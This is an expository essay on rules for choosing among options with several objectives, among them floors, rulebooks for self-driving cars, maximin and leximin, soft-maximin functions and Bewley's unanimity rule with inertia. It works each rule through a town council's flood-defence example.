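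Suppose the thresholds are 0 on ecology and +4 on safety, with budget last. No scheme meets both, so the conjunctive rule rejects them all. If ecology comes first, the wetlands and doing nothing tie at 0, and the wetlands win on safety. If safety comes first, the dam and the levees tie at +4, and the levees win because they do less harm to the river. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the order of the thresholds doesn't matter when an option can meet all of them at once. With thresholds of −2 on ecology and +2 on safety, the levees and the wetlands meet both, and the levees win on budget whichever threshold comes first. This is the same result as maximising the budget score under hard constraints.

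They also distinguish thresholds from slacks. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" sets a threshold, while "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" sets a slack. The requirement a slack sets depends on the available options. If the council demands at least half of the best attainable safety score, the requirement is +4 while the dam is an option and +2 once the geologists have ruled it out.

A council that cannot say whether keeping houses dry matters more than protecting life in the river would struggle to rank its objectives strictly from first to last. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses a less strict structure called a rulebook, designed for systems such as self-driving cars. Each rule in it has a number for how badly a plan violates that rule. The designer can give one rule priority over another, rank two rules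 equally, or leave them unranked. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, for every rule on which A does worse, A does better on some rule with higher priority.

The violations depend on what other road users do, so each rule also gets a risk measure ρ, which reduces the possible violations to one number, and a threshold γ. Only the excess, max(ρ − γ, 0), counts against a plan. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a group of pedestrians on the pavement, 25 metres ahead. If one of them steps into the road, the four possible manoeuvres lead to these violations:

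| Manoeuvre | Collision (impact speed squared) | Lane departure (metres) | Traffic flow | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Keep speed, move over | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Avoiding collisions has priority over lane keeping, which has priority over traffic flow and comfort, and those two are unranked. Suppose the designer judges collisions by the worst case and sets the other thresholds to zero. With a collision threshold of 225 or more, the car keeps its speed. Between 175 and 225 it slows gently, and below 175 it brakes to a stop. As with the three floors for the flood schemes, each threshold has its own winner. (The worst case also hides something. Slowing down raises the chance of a collision from 0.1% to 1%, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross.)

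Wongpiromsarn proves that this kind of comparison never runs in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Bouyssou's outranking methods do not guarantee this. Wongpiromsarn also proves that if no plan beats the chosen one, but an alternative has a smaller excess on one rule, then the chosen plan must do better than that alternative on another rule that is not lower in priority, in at least some circumstances that have a real chance of occurring. The proof requires only that larger violations never lower the measured risk. A stronger version, which compares plans in individual circumstances, requires that larger violations always raise the measured risk if they have any chance of occurring.

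The car's designer can therefore always point to a reason for the choice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the reason is a good one. The compensating advantage may be tiny, and it may fall under a rule that the designer didn't rank against the first. The proof also takes the priorities and thresholds as given.

A third result shows a weakness that floors share. If any plan stays within every threshold, the unbeaten plans are exactly those that do, and the rulebook ranks them equally. With a threshold of 2 points of loss on each objective, the levees, the wetlands and doing nothing would all count as equally good. The rulebook would give the town no reason to build unless the town added another rule, such as one that treats each unprotected house as a violation.

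### The jump at the floor

Suppose the council sets its floor at −1, which the levees just meet. A new survey then lowers their ecology score to −1.1. The levees' total falls only from 8 to 7.9, still well above the wetlands' 6, but the council must now build the wetlands, which score four points lower on money and two lower on safety. A small change in a threshold can also change what the car does when it must choose between stopping and moving over. With a lane-departure threshold of one metre, it moves over and passes the pedestrians at full speed. If the threshold is slightly lower, it brakes hard to a stop.

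A small measurement error can change the choice under any rule that selects a single option. Under a weighted sum, this happens only when the leading options have nearly equal totals, so the error does little harm by the council's own standard. With a floor, a small error can switch the choice between options with very different totals. A contractor whose design scores −2.1 against a floor of −2 also has a strong incentive to find a surveyor who will score it −1.9.

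A sharp line has two advantages: inspectors can check it, and a developer cannot weaken it by offering a little more money each time. Sometimes the harm itself rises suddenly at a threshold, as when a river's oxygen falls below the level its fish need. The council's difficulty is greatest where the harm grows smoothly and the line is only a convention.

One way to soften a veto is to build it up gradually. *A multiple criteria methodology for priority based portfolio selection* (2018) gives a formula with a lower threshold p and a veto threshold v. If option b beats option a on some objective by a gap g, the objection to a is 0 when g is at most p, 1 when g is more than v, and (g − p) ÷ (v − p) in between. With p at 2 and v at 6, a gap of 4 produces an objection of 0.5. There is still a jump, because the method then applies a cut-off to the overall credibility of "a outranks b". But the jump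 comes after the method has weighed all the objectives together, so one doubtful measurement is less likely to decide the outcome.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the town builds levees upstream this year, in the centre next year and downstream the year after, and each project lowers the river's score by one point. If the council resets the score to zero before each project, all three pass a floor of −2. Together they lower the score by 3, and the council would have refused a single project that did the same. A developer who understands the rule can split the dam into six stages that each score −1 and have all of them approved.

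The remedy is a cumulative budget. The council sets a minimum total score B_i for each objective over some period and permits a new project only if the total so far, including that project's score, is at least B_i. With B_i = −2 for ecology, the first two levee projects pass and use up the allowance, so the council refuses the third.

The same arithmetic applies to rulebooks. Wongpiromsarn notes that existing planning algorithms for rulebooks require violations to add up when the planner joins one stretch of a trajectory to the next. Violations measured as the excess over a threshold don't add up this way, because applying the threshold to each stretch is more lenient than applying it to the total. If a car drifts one metre on each of three stretches and the threshold is two metres, its excess is zero on every stretch but max(3 − 2, 0) = 1 metre for the whole journey.

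A budget favours whichever projects come first. If two minor projects have used up the allowance, a third that would protect the hospital is rejected, even though the council would have chosen it over both. The council can reduce this problem by comparing several years' projects together. It also has to decide whether gains refill the budget. Letting the wetlands' +3 offset earlier damage is reasonable if the river recovers, but new wetlands do not bring back a species that has died out. Adding the points may also understate the harm, because a river that has survived two losses may not survive a third of the same size.

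A simple running total also ignores unavoidable future losses. If the town must dredge the river in five years and lose 2 points, a budget of −2 leaves no room for other losses today, yet the running total would still allow the levees. Dima and colleagues' agent avoids this by working backwards from the end of the task. Before each step, it calculates which totals it can still reach, and it takes only steps that keep the target within reach. When every result is certain, this is equivalent to setting aside part of the budget for future losses. When results are uncertain, the guarantee covers only the average, so a run of bad luck can still take the river below its limit.

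A cumulative budget doesn't replace the floor on each decision. A ten-year budget of −10 alone would let the council approve the dam, which loses 6 points, in the first year. Adding a per-decision floor of −2 would rule out the dam as a single decision, and the budget would guard against building it in small stages.

### Where the floors come from

A physical limit is the firmest basis for setting a floor at a particular number. If trout die below a certain oxygen level, the council can protect them by setting the floor slightly above that level, with a margin for measurement error. An ecologist still has to convert oxygen levels into points on the town's scale. Few objectives have such a limit. A budget deficit, for example, has no natural point at which it becomes intolerable.

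Hansson warns that a disturbed ecosystem may never regain its balance. This is a strong reason for the council to set a floor, but it gives little help in deciding how high the floor should be, because it doesn't identify the point at which damage becomes irreversible. Small losses can add up to irreversible damage to the river as surely as one large loss can cause it, so the argument supports a cumulative budget better than a floor that is reset for each project.

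The law supplies floors that the council did not invent for this decision and cannot quietly lower. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write the rulebook and that designers could then add risk measures and thresholds for planning. Obeying a legal limit isn't always the safe choice, however. Wongpiromsarn observes that on a highway where the limit is 65 miles per hour and most people drive at 80, a car may increase the risk of an accident either by obeying the limit or by keeping up with traffic.

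For everything else, the council has to ask residents. Their consent is a good reason to adopt a floor, since they will live with the result, but asking them directly for the number may not reveal what they would accept. Ersek Uyanık warns that decision-makers may give arbitrary values when asked for a model's parameters, because they cannot be expected to know what the parameters do. She recommends asking about concrete cases, and she finds the line between acceptable and unacceptable by repeatedly halving the range. The council could describe a scheme that does well on money and safety but scores −3 on ecology and ask residents whether they would accept it. If they would, it asks about −4.5, and if not, about −1.5. Three answers narrow a range of 6 points to 0.75.

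Bouyssou describes a similar method for vetoes. The analyst imagines two options. The first is better on every objective except one, where it is among the worst and the second is among the best. If people still judge the first option at least as good as the second, that objective needs no veto. If they don't, the analyst narrows the gap on that objective until they do, and sets the veto threshold slightly above that gap. Bouyssou thinks it makes little sense to search for the "true" value, since the decision-maker is often a remote body such as a state or a firm, with only partly formed preferences. He recommends testing how the result changes with other plausible values.

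Simon also suggests basing a floor on the value of the best alternative. A house seller's minimum can be the price at which selling and keeping the house are equally attractive. Similarly, the town could set its budget floor at whatever the money would achieve elsewhere.

If the council cannot defend any particular number, it could raise one common floor under all the objectives until only one option is left. In the first flood table, the dam drops out when the floor rises above −6, the levees drop out above −1, and doing nothing drops out above 0. That leaves the wetlands, which maximin also picks.

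## Choosing the option whose worst score is highest

Maximin picks the option a whose worst score, min_i x_i(a), is highest. Raising one common floor until a single option is left gives the same choice. With maximin, the council no longer has to justify a floor of −2 rather than −3, but maximin uses only each option's worst score.

Suppose again that the river would lose 2 points if the council did nothing, and leave farmland aside. Relative to doing nothing, the dam scores (+10, +8, −4) on budget, safety and ecology, the levees score (+5, +4, +1) and the wetlands score (+1, +2, +5). The levees and the wetlands both have a lowest score of +1, so they tie under maximin. A scheme scoring (+1, +1, +1) would tie with them too, even though both dominate it.

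### Breaking ties with leximin

Leximin, short for lexical maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest scores. The council sorts each option's scores from lowest to highest. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) defines option a as better than option b if a has the higher score at the first position where their sorted scores differ. The levees' sorted scores are (1, 4, 5) and the wetlands' are (1, 2, 5). Their lowest scores are equal, so the levees rank higher because their second-lowest score is 4 and the wetlands' is 2.

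The tie-break matters most when every option has the same bad score on one objective. Suppose a new national motorway will lower the town's air quality by 10 points whatever the council does, and the council scores air quality relative to today. All four options then have a lowest score of −10, so maximin ties them all and no longer protects the river. Leximin still ranks the options as it would if air quality were not on the list, because the −10 is the same for all of them.

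Otherwise leximin seldom changes the answer, because exact ties are rare in measured scores. If a more precise survey put the levees' ecology at +1.0 and the wetlands' budget at +1.1, leximin would pick the wetlands regardless of the levees' lead on safety. Rounding to whole points would restore the tie, and leximin would pick the levees. Leximin also doesn't solve the farmland problem, because there is no tie to break.

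When engineers can adjust the designs, finding the leximin choice takes several rounds. *Lexicographic Minimax Load Balancing for T-Adaptive Segment Routing* (2026) applies the loss version of the rule to traffic in computer networks. The method first finds the lowest achievable value for the heaviest load. Among the arrangements that reach that value, it then minimises the second-heaviest load, then the third-heaviest, and so on. The part of the network that carries the second-heaviest load can differ between arrangements, so the solver has to identify that part while minimising its load.

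Leximin is easy to confuse with the lexicographic method, in which the decision-maker ranks the objectives by importance beforehand. *A Homotopy Framework for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) describes this method as starting with the most important objective and improving each later one only if the results already achieved stay the same. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, use the word "leximin" for this fixed ordering. The two rules can lead to different choices. Against the declining river, the lexicographic method picks the dam if budget or safety comes first and the wetlands if ecology does. Leximin picks the levees, which the lexicographic method would not pick under any ranking, because leximin orders each option's scores and treats all objectives equally.

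### The axioms behind leximin

Economists have defended leximin by listing conditions that a fair rule should meet and proving that only leximin meets them all. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, did this for a planner who ranks states of society by the welfare of each person in them. With objectives in place of people, their conditions are:

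- Independence: the ranking of two options depends only on the scores of those two.
- Strong Pareto: an option that dominates another is better.
- Anonymity: the names of the objectives don't matter, so +10 on budget with −6 on ecology is as good as −6 on budget with +10 on ecology, other scores being equal.
- Extremist equity: if two options differ on only two objectives, and the same one of these has the lower score under both options, the better option is the one that raises the lower score, provided that it also remains the lower one.

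The last condition is a strict form of Hammond equity, named after the economist Peter Hammond. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) defines Hammond equity as the condition that x is at least as good as y whenever y_j > x_j > x_i > y_i and x and y agree everywhere else. The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle applies only if the total also stays the same, and it then ranks x strictly higher. Both principles cover a move from (0, 100) to (40, 60). Only Hammond equity covers a move from (0, 100) to (1, 2), so it allows a 97-point fall in the total for a one-point rise in the lower score.

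Extremist equity compares two objectives at a time, but applying it repeatedly can settle conflicts among more. In the first flood table, the dam scores (10, 8, −6). Raising ecology to 0 and cutting safety to 1.5 gives (10, 1.5, 0), which is better by extremist equity. Raising ecology to 0.5 and cutting budget to 2.5 then gives (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), which is better still. By anonymity, this is as good as (0.5, 1.5, 2.5), which the wetlands dominate with (1, 2, 3). So anyone who accepts the four conditions must rank the wetlands above the dam.

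Anonymity is a natural requirement when the scores belong to people, since nobody's welfare should count for less because of who they are, but it is harder to justify for objectives. A council may well think that a point of flood safety matters more than a point of farmland, and it would have to build that judgement into the scales before using leximin.

d'Aspremont and Gevers also prove a version that shows what kind of comparison leximin needs. It replaces extremist equity with three other conditions. One is that objectives on which all the options score the same cannot affect the ranking. Another rules out the mirror image of leximin, which gives priority to the highest scores. The third, co-ordinality, is that the ranking stays the same if someone puts all the scores through one increasing function, such as cubing them. Cubing leaves −6 below −1 whichever objectives the scores come from,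 so comparisons of levels survive. Comparisons of gains don't, because the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are equal before cubing but become 7 and 19 afterwards.

An equal-weight sum depends instead on how gains on different objectives compare. Each objective's zero can move separately without affecting the ranking, which is why changing the river's baseline left the weighted sum's ranking alone. D'Aspremont and Gevers trace the whole disagreement between the two rules to this difference in information. But they consider the work that leximin appears to save a planner in gathering information illusory once comparisons between people are allowed. That seems right for the council too, since someone who can say that losing 3 points of fields is worse than losing 2 points of river can usually say something about how much worse.

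### Large gains refused to avoid small losses

Maximin and leximin rank a scheme that scores +1,000 on budget, safety and ecology but −0.01 on farmland below doing nothing, which scores 0 on all four. However much the three large scores rise, the ranking stays the same. When every option does harm, maximin also prefers an option that scores −5 on all four objectives to one that scores −6 on ecology and +10 on everything else.

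Harsanyi (1975) made this complaint against Rawls's difference principle in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the drug would do far more good for the other patient.

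The result in Harsanyi's example depends on how one scores the outcomes. If the score is the time each patient has left to live, whoever goes untreated scores about zero. Maximin then ties the two choices, and leximin gives the drug to the healthy patient, who would live longer with it. Harsanyi's verdict follows if the score reflects each patient's whole condition, so that the cancer patient is worse off whoever gets the drug. But his general point doesn't depend on this example. Maximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off person's interest, even when that interest is trivial and everyone else has a vital interest in the opposite choice.

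According to Harsanyi, Rawls knew of such implications and accepted them. Rawls thought that favouring one person because he would gain more treats the other merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource he has no prior claim to does not use him for anything. If it did, he added, sacrificing one person's vital need to another's trivial one would be a worse case of the same wrong. Rawls's argument is even weaker when applied to objectives, since an objective such as a budget cannot be wronged. It keeps some force where an objective represents the interests of particular people, as preserving farmland does for farmers.

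Rawls also warned against relying on counterexamples, since every theory is probably wrong somewhere and what matters is which is closest to right overall. Harsanyi agreed that the two approaches would recommend much the same thing in most situations. He thought they should therefore be judged by the cases where they differ, especially when the counterexamples challenge a theory's basic principle.

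Rawls also replies that the conflict may seldom arise. *Would Helping the Poor Benefit Everybody?* explains his idea of a chain-connected society, where improving the position of the least advantaged group improves everyone else's. Maximin then requires no sacrifice from the other groups. Whether a society is like this is a question of fact. The flood schemes lack this property, since moving from the levees to the wetlands helps the river but lowers the budget score by 4 points and the safety score by 2.

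If the scores are only co-ordinal, a defender of the rule can answer that "a large gain" means nothing, because such scores allow comparisons of levels but not of gains. This answer is consistent, but it gives up a lot, because the council could no longer say that a gain of a thousand points in flood safety is larger than a gain of one point in farmland.

The most troublesome reply is that the alternatives to maximin have unwelcome consequences. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) proves that anyone who accepts replication invariance must either accept maximin or agree that a tiny gain to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off, which most people deny. Replication invariance means that making several copies of a whole population leaves the ranking unchanged.

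A simplified version of the argument starts with 1,000 identical towns, each scoring −6 on ecology and +10 on budget. Saving one town's river raises that town's ecology score by 1 point and lowers every town's budget score by 0.01. Someone who refuses to sacrifice a river for tiny savings, however many towns share them, must approve of saving it. The same reasoning applies to each remaining river. After all 1,000 are saved, each town has gained 1 point on ecology and lost 10 on budget. By replication invariance, a single town should accept that exchange too. With more towns and higher initial budget scores, the budget loss accepted for one point of ecology can grow without limit, as long as ecology stays the lower score.

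In a questionnaire study reported in *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010), a majority of participants rejected both kinds of tyranny. Rejecting both is possible, but it may require giving up other standard principles, such as replication invariance.

The dilemma explains why maximin still has defenders, but it doesn't show that maximin is a sensible compromise. Some defenders have tried to prove that it balances equality against efficiency. Barrett (2020) argues that every existing proof of this kind becomes an impossibility result once it includes a formal property that any reasonable conception of equality must have. He leaves open whether maximin has some other justification.

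### Softening the rule

In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne look for a position between utilitarianism, which gives the worse-off no priority, and leximin, which gives them absolute priority. For objectives, a simple way to do this is to weight each option's scores by rank. The council multiplies an option's lowest score by 1, the second-lowest by α, the third-lowest by α² and so on, then adds the results. With α equal to 1, this is the equal-weight sum. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* reports that the rank-weighted sum approaches leximin as α falls towards zero, but that no formula giving each option a single number can represent leximin exactly.

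In the first flood table, the wetlands win when α is below about 0.62, the levees between 0.62 and 0.68, and the dam above that. With farmland added, doing nothing wins below 0.42, the wetlands between 0.42 and 0.72, and the dam above 0.72. So the council can avoid choosing the dam without letting the farmers' one-point loss stop it from acting, but it needs a reason for the α it picks, such as 0.5.

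Smith and colleagues soften maximin differently. They put each score through a curve that falls steeply for losses and flattens out for gains, then add up the results. Their starting point is an earlier function called MORE (multi-objective reward exponential):

f(x) = −exp(−x)

Here exp(−x) is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. A loss of 6 points contributes about −403, while a gain of 10 contributes almost exactly zero. ELA (exponential loss aversion) adds 1, so that a score of zero counts as zero:

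f(x) = 1 − exp(−x)

For a given list of objectives, MORE and ELA rank the options identically, since the totals differ only by the number of objectives. In both functions, gains soon stop mattering. SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion) keeps the ELA curve for losses and uses a logarithm for gains:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

The levees' SFELLA total is ln 6 + ln 5 + (1 − e), or 1.79 + 1.61 − 1.72 = 1.68. The three functions give these totals for the first flood table:

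| Option | Equal-weight sum | MORE | ELA | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 12 | −403.4 | −400.4 | −397.8 |
| Levees | 8 | −2.74 | 0.26 | 1.68 |
| Wetlands | 6 | −0.55 | 2.45 | 3.18 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The wetlands score highest under all three functions, as they did under maximin. When farmland is added as an objective, the soft rules and maximin choose differently. The wetlands lose one point on farmland, which lowers their SFELLA total by 1.72, to 1.46, but that is still better than doing nothing. The levees fall to about −17.4 because they lose 3 points on farmland, and the dam stays near −398. Smith and colleagues designed the functions with this problem in mind and tested them on software agents learning simple simulated tasks.

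They also propose two other functions. LELA adds x to the ELA formula so that large gains still count in full. In the first table, it scores the wetlands slightly higher than the levees, at 8.45 to 8.26. SEBA adds up the scores on ordinary goals and subtracts the squares of the scores on safety measures. Safety scores must never rise above zero, as with the number of violations with a minus sign in front, so the wetlands' +3 on ecology could not be used as a safety score.

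### What the soft version gives up

Maximin never picks an option that harms any objective when doing nothing is available and harms none. ELA gives a weaker guarantee. Each gain adds less than 1 to the total, and a loss of L points subtracts exp(L) − 1. With k objectives, gains on at most k − 1 of them can offset the loss, so an option can beat doing nothing only if L is below ln k. This sets an implicit floor on each objective's score of about −1.39 with four objectives and −3.91 with fifty.

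SFELLA has no such floor, because a logarithm grows without limit. A gain on one objective that exactly offsets a loss of L points on another has to be exp(exp(L) − 1) − 1 points:

| Loss | Gain needed on one other objective |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 594 |
| 3 | About 194 million |

The council's protection seems close to a guarantee when few objectives share the gains, but it weakens when many do. Gains of 2 points on each of eighteen other objectives are enough to outweigh a 3-point loss on the river. A promoter could therefore weaken the protection by padding the list with near-copies of the objectives on which the scheme does well.

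Small losses get little protection too. Near zero, the SFELLA curve has the same slope on both sides, so a loss of 0.1 lowers the score by about 0.105 and a gain of 0.12 raises it by 0.113, and the council would accept the exchange. If it made thirty such decisions and judged each one separately, the river would be down 3 points and the budget up 3.6. Losing 3 points on the river in a single decision would require a gain of 194 million. To prevent small losses from adding up this way, the council would have to apply the curve to running totals.

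SFELLA's result also depends on how much one point represents, even if every objective uses the same unit. If the council divides all the scores in the first table by 10, SFELLA gives the levees 0.64, the wetlands 0.54 and the dam 0.46, so the levees win. If it divides them by 100, the dam wins. Maximin would pick the wetlands at every scale. SFELLA's curve is nearly straight close to zero, so SFELLA behaves like an ordinary sum when the scores are small and more like maximin when they are large.

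Smith and colleagues multiply each score by a scaling factor c_i before applying the curve, and they suggest that people could set these factors or the agent could learn them. In their experiments, they left every factor at 1. To choose the factors, the town would have to decide how serious a one-point loss is on each objective, in absolute terms. That is more information than leximin or the equal-weight sum requires.

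SFELLA handles one case better than maximin. Under SFELLA, a scheme scoring −6 on ecology and +10 on the other three objectives totals about −395, and one scoring −5 on all four totals about −590. SFELLA picks the first because it counts all the harms, not only the worst.

A council that wants a guarantee for the river can first set a floor for the river, then use SFELLA to choose among the schemes that meet it. The choice of units matters less this way, because changing the units cannot make an excluded scheme eligible again.

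### Measuring from the best or from the bottom

Minimizing the weighted Chebyshev distance is another rule related to maximin. The council notes the best score on each objective, z_i, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from those scores, max_i w_i(z_i − x_i(a)), is smallest. In the first table the best scores are +10, +8 and +3. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 9 for the dam, 5 for the levees, 9 for the wetlands and 10 for doing nothing, so the council picks the levees.

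No positive weights could put the levees first in a weighted sum. Under the Chebyshev distance, they come first whenever the weight on ecology is between 5/9 and 9/4 and the other weights are 1. If the council measures from a point slightly above the best scores, it can find weights that put any undominated option first. This makes the method useful for exploring compromises.

The method offers no particular protection against harm, though, because it measures every score from the best available one and ignores the status quo. Missing 10 points of possible revenue therefore counts for more than losing 6 points on the river. The levees still rank first when farmland is added, even though the farmers lose 3 points. The best scores also depend on which options are in the table, so if the geologists rule out the dam, the levees and the wetlands tie.

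The council can instead use a sum of logarithms, which measures scores up from a low reference point. For each objective, it chooses a reference score d_i below all the options' scores. It then picks the option with the largest sum of ln(x_i(a) − d_i), which is also the option with the largest product of those differences. With every reference score at −10, the products are 1,440 for the dam, 1,890 for the levees, 1,716 for the wetlands and 1,000 for doing nothing. The levees win, but if the council adds farmland as an objective, the wetlands do.

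| Rule | Three objectives | With farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin and leximin | Wetlands | Do nothing |
| ELA and SFELLA | Wetlands | Wetlands |
| Chebyshev distance, equal weights | Levees | Levees |
| Sum of logarithms, measured from −10 | Levees | Wetlands |

Unlike SFELLA, the sum of logarithms ranks the options the same way whatever the units. If the ecologists switch to units ten times larger and convert the reference score as well, every option's total falls by the same amount, ln 10. The choice of reference scores still affects the ranking. With three objectives, measuring from −20 makes the dam win. Measuring from −2 excludes the dam and makes the wetlands win, because the levees' −1 on ecology is now close to the reference score. As a score approaches its reference score, its logarithm falls without limit, so each reference score acts as a minimum with a steep penalty just above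 it, and the council again has to decide where to set that minimum.

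## Acting only if no objective ends up worse than the status quo

The council could set that minimum at the status quo, as the status-quo rule does, and so avoid having to defend a number such as −2. Like a vote that must be unanimous, the rule rejects a scheme if even one objective ends up worse than the status quo. It can also be applied to people, rejecting a scheme if anyone judges that it leaves them worse off, or to rival beliefs about the future, rejecting a scheme if its expected result under any of them is worse than the status quo. Adding an objective, person or belief can block more schemes but can never unblock one.

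### Unanimity among beliefs

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, develops the version for beliefs. He takes up Frank Knight's distinction, made in 1921, between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, so that a person facing any two options either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Bewley drops this assumption for options that depend on unknown probabilities. If preferences still meet the other usual conditions, he proves, there is a set Π of probability distributions such that the person prefers x to y exactly when

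E_π[x] > E_π[y] for every π in Π

Here E_π[x] is the expected score of x, which is its average over the possible states of the world, weighted by the probabilities in π. If Π contains only one distribution, the person simply maximises expected score. If it contains several, x may do better under one and y under another, and the person then has no preference either way. (The comparison is strict, so a scheme that only breaks even under one belief fails Bewley's test but passes the status-quo rule.)

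Suppose one of the town's two hydrologists puts the chance of a major flood in the next thirty years at 20%, and the other puts it at 60%. The council is considering a high wall, a low wall and a riverside market. So that the hydrologists disagree only about probabilities, each project gets one overall score if there is a major flood and another if there isn't, both relative to doing nothing.

| Project | Major flood | No major flood | Expected score at 20% | Expected score at 60% |
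|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wall | +10 | −4 | −1.2 | +4.4 |
| Low wall | +6 | −1 | +0.4 | +3.2 |
| Market | −6 | +4 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the low wall beats doing nothing under both forecasts. The high wall is worth building only if the chance of a flood is above 29%, and the market only if it is below 40%. Both thresholds lie between the two forecasts, so each of these two projects is better than doing nothing under one forecast and worse under the other, which makes it incomparable with doing nothing. Bewley's set would also include every probability between 20% and 60%, but expected scores change linearly with the probability, so the council only has to check the two ends.

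Incomparability differs from a tie. If the high wall and doing nothing were exactly tied, any small improvement to the wall would make it the better option. But raising both of the wall's scores by one point gives −0.2 and +5.4, and the hydrologists still disagree about whether it is better than doing nothing. Many options remain incomparable with doing nothing because an option has to improve enough to be better even under the belief least favourable to it.

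If a third hydrologist puts the chance at 10%, the low wall's expected score under that belief is −0.3, and no option passes. Bastianello, Faro and Santos's *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes the same rule for a panel of experts advising a government, such as epidemiologists comparing a lockdown with herd immunity. Each expert has a veto, and when they disagree, the government falls back on the most pessimistic expert's valuation of each policy. This can lead to choices the government regrets once new information arrives. Bastianello, Faro and Santos propose adding experts whose beliefs combine those of the existing ones, and they accept that this makes disagreement more likely.

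Research can reduce disagreement about probabilities, but not conflict between objectives. If a new study narrows the range to between 30% and 35%, all three projects pass. The dam, however, will harm the river no matter how much research is done.

Bewley offers the theory partly to explain how people behave. Ordinary theory implies that two people who disagree about a probability should be willing to bet with each other, yet people often argue over joint decisions and seldom bet on them. In his theory, they bet only if one person's lowest probability is above the other's highest. A hydrologist whose range is 20% to 40% won't bet with one whose range is 30% to 60%, but might with one whose range is 50% to 60%.

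### Why stay put when the options are incomparable?

Unanimity ranks neither the high wall nor doing nothing above the other, so it doesn't settle which the council should choose. Bewley therefore adds an inertia assumption, that a person keeps to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. He presents this as his main new contribution, since earlier writers had already studied incomplete preferences. On his account, inertia is consistent with rationality but not required by it, and choosing an option incomparable with the status quo would be equally rational.

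He defends inertia by arguing that it prevents exploitation. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) contrasts Bewley's rule with its opposite, which counts one option as at least as good as another if at least one belief supports that ranking. This permissive rule can compare any two options, but its rankings can contradict each other. Suppose the council plans the low wall. It drops the wall for the market because the first hydrologist expects 2.0 from the market and 0.4 from the wall. Then it drops the market for doing nothing because the second hydrologist expects the market to score −2.0. Both hydrologists think the low wall is better than doing nothing, so they can persuade the council to plan it again. If every change of plan costs a fee, the town can repeat this cycle until its money runs out.

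Bewley's rule makes such a circle impossible. Each change of plan must raise the expected score under every belief, so a series of changes can't lead back to the original plan. However, a council that trusted a single hydrologist would also avoid circles, so the argument supports inertia only for someone who already has incomplete preferences. Bewley defends incomplete preferences by arguing that rationality doesn't require a complete ranking when the probabilities are unknown. He defines a rational person as someone who does the best they can for their own interests and values, which doesn't imply that every choice must maximise something.

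The status quo is harder to define for someone who plans ahead, because a plan for a whole life already covers future choices. Bewley gives three versions of inertia. In the first, an alternative appears that the person had given no chance of appearing, and the status quo is the plan made before that. The second allows for alternatives that the person expected but can still identify as new when they arrive. The person chooses a plan that uses them only if every plan that ignored them would be worse than some other available plan, and Bewley proves that such a plan exists. The third does not assume a complete plan. People make rough plans as they go along and abandon them only when they judge that an improvement requires it. Bewley thinks this loose version is probably the one to use in practice, and it is the closest to how a council works.

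With inertia, the decision depends on what the town already has. If it already had the high wall, demolishing it would score −10 in a flood and +4 otherwise, for an expected +1.2 if the chance of a flood is 20% and −4.4 if it is 60%. The council would therefore keep an existing high wall but not build a new one, even though the river and the hydrologists' estimates are the same in both cases. Many councils may behave this way, but it is hard to see why the wall already being there should make it a good idea.

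A still more cautious rule shows why a new option has to be compared with the status quo in the same state of the world. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2022) studies people who abandon the status quo only if the new option's worst expected result beats the status quo's best. Suppose the council now scores a flood at −10 and a dry period at 0, instead of measuring from doing nothing. Doing nothing then has an expected score of −2 if the chance of a flood is 20% and −6 if it is 60%. New drains that add one point in both states raise these to −1 and −5. Bewley's rule accepts the drains because they are one point better under every belief. The stricter rule rejects them because their worst expected score, −5, is below the best for doing nothing, −2, even though they help whether or not the flood comes.

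Echenique and colleagues mainly intend their rule to describe people who cannot work out how results vary from state to state. They cite experiments in which people fail to choose an option that is better in every state. A council avoids that mistake if it scores every scheme, state by state, as a change from the status quo.

### A coin toss between two schemes that fail

Suppose two contractors each propose a small scheme. The first would score +4 on budget and −2 on ecology, and the second −2 on budget and +4 on ecology. The status-quo rule rejects both. But if the council tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the expected score is (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = +1 on each objective. A council that applies the rule to expected scores would therefore approve the coin toss and end up building a scheme it had rejected.

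The numbers come from an example in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023), in which a consumer trades apples for oranges. Lederman turns the complaint into an axiom called negative dominance, under which anyone who strictly prefers lottery f to lottery g must strictly prefer some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g. His consumer doesn't prefer either trade to keeping the fruit they already have, and the lottery will result in one of those trades, so there seems to be no reason to prefer the lottery.

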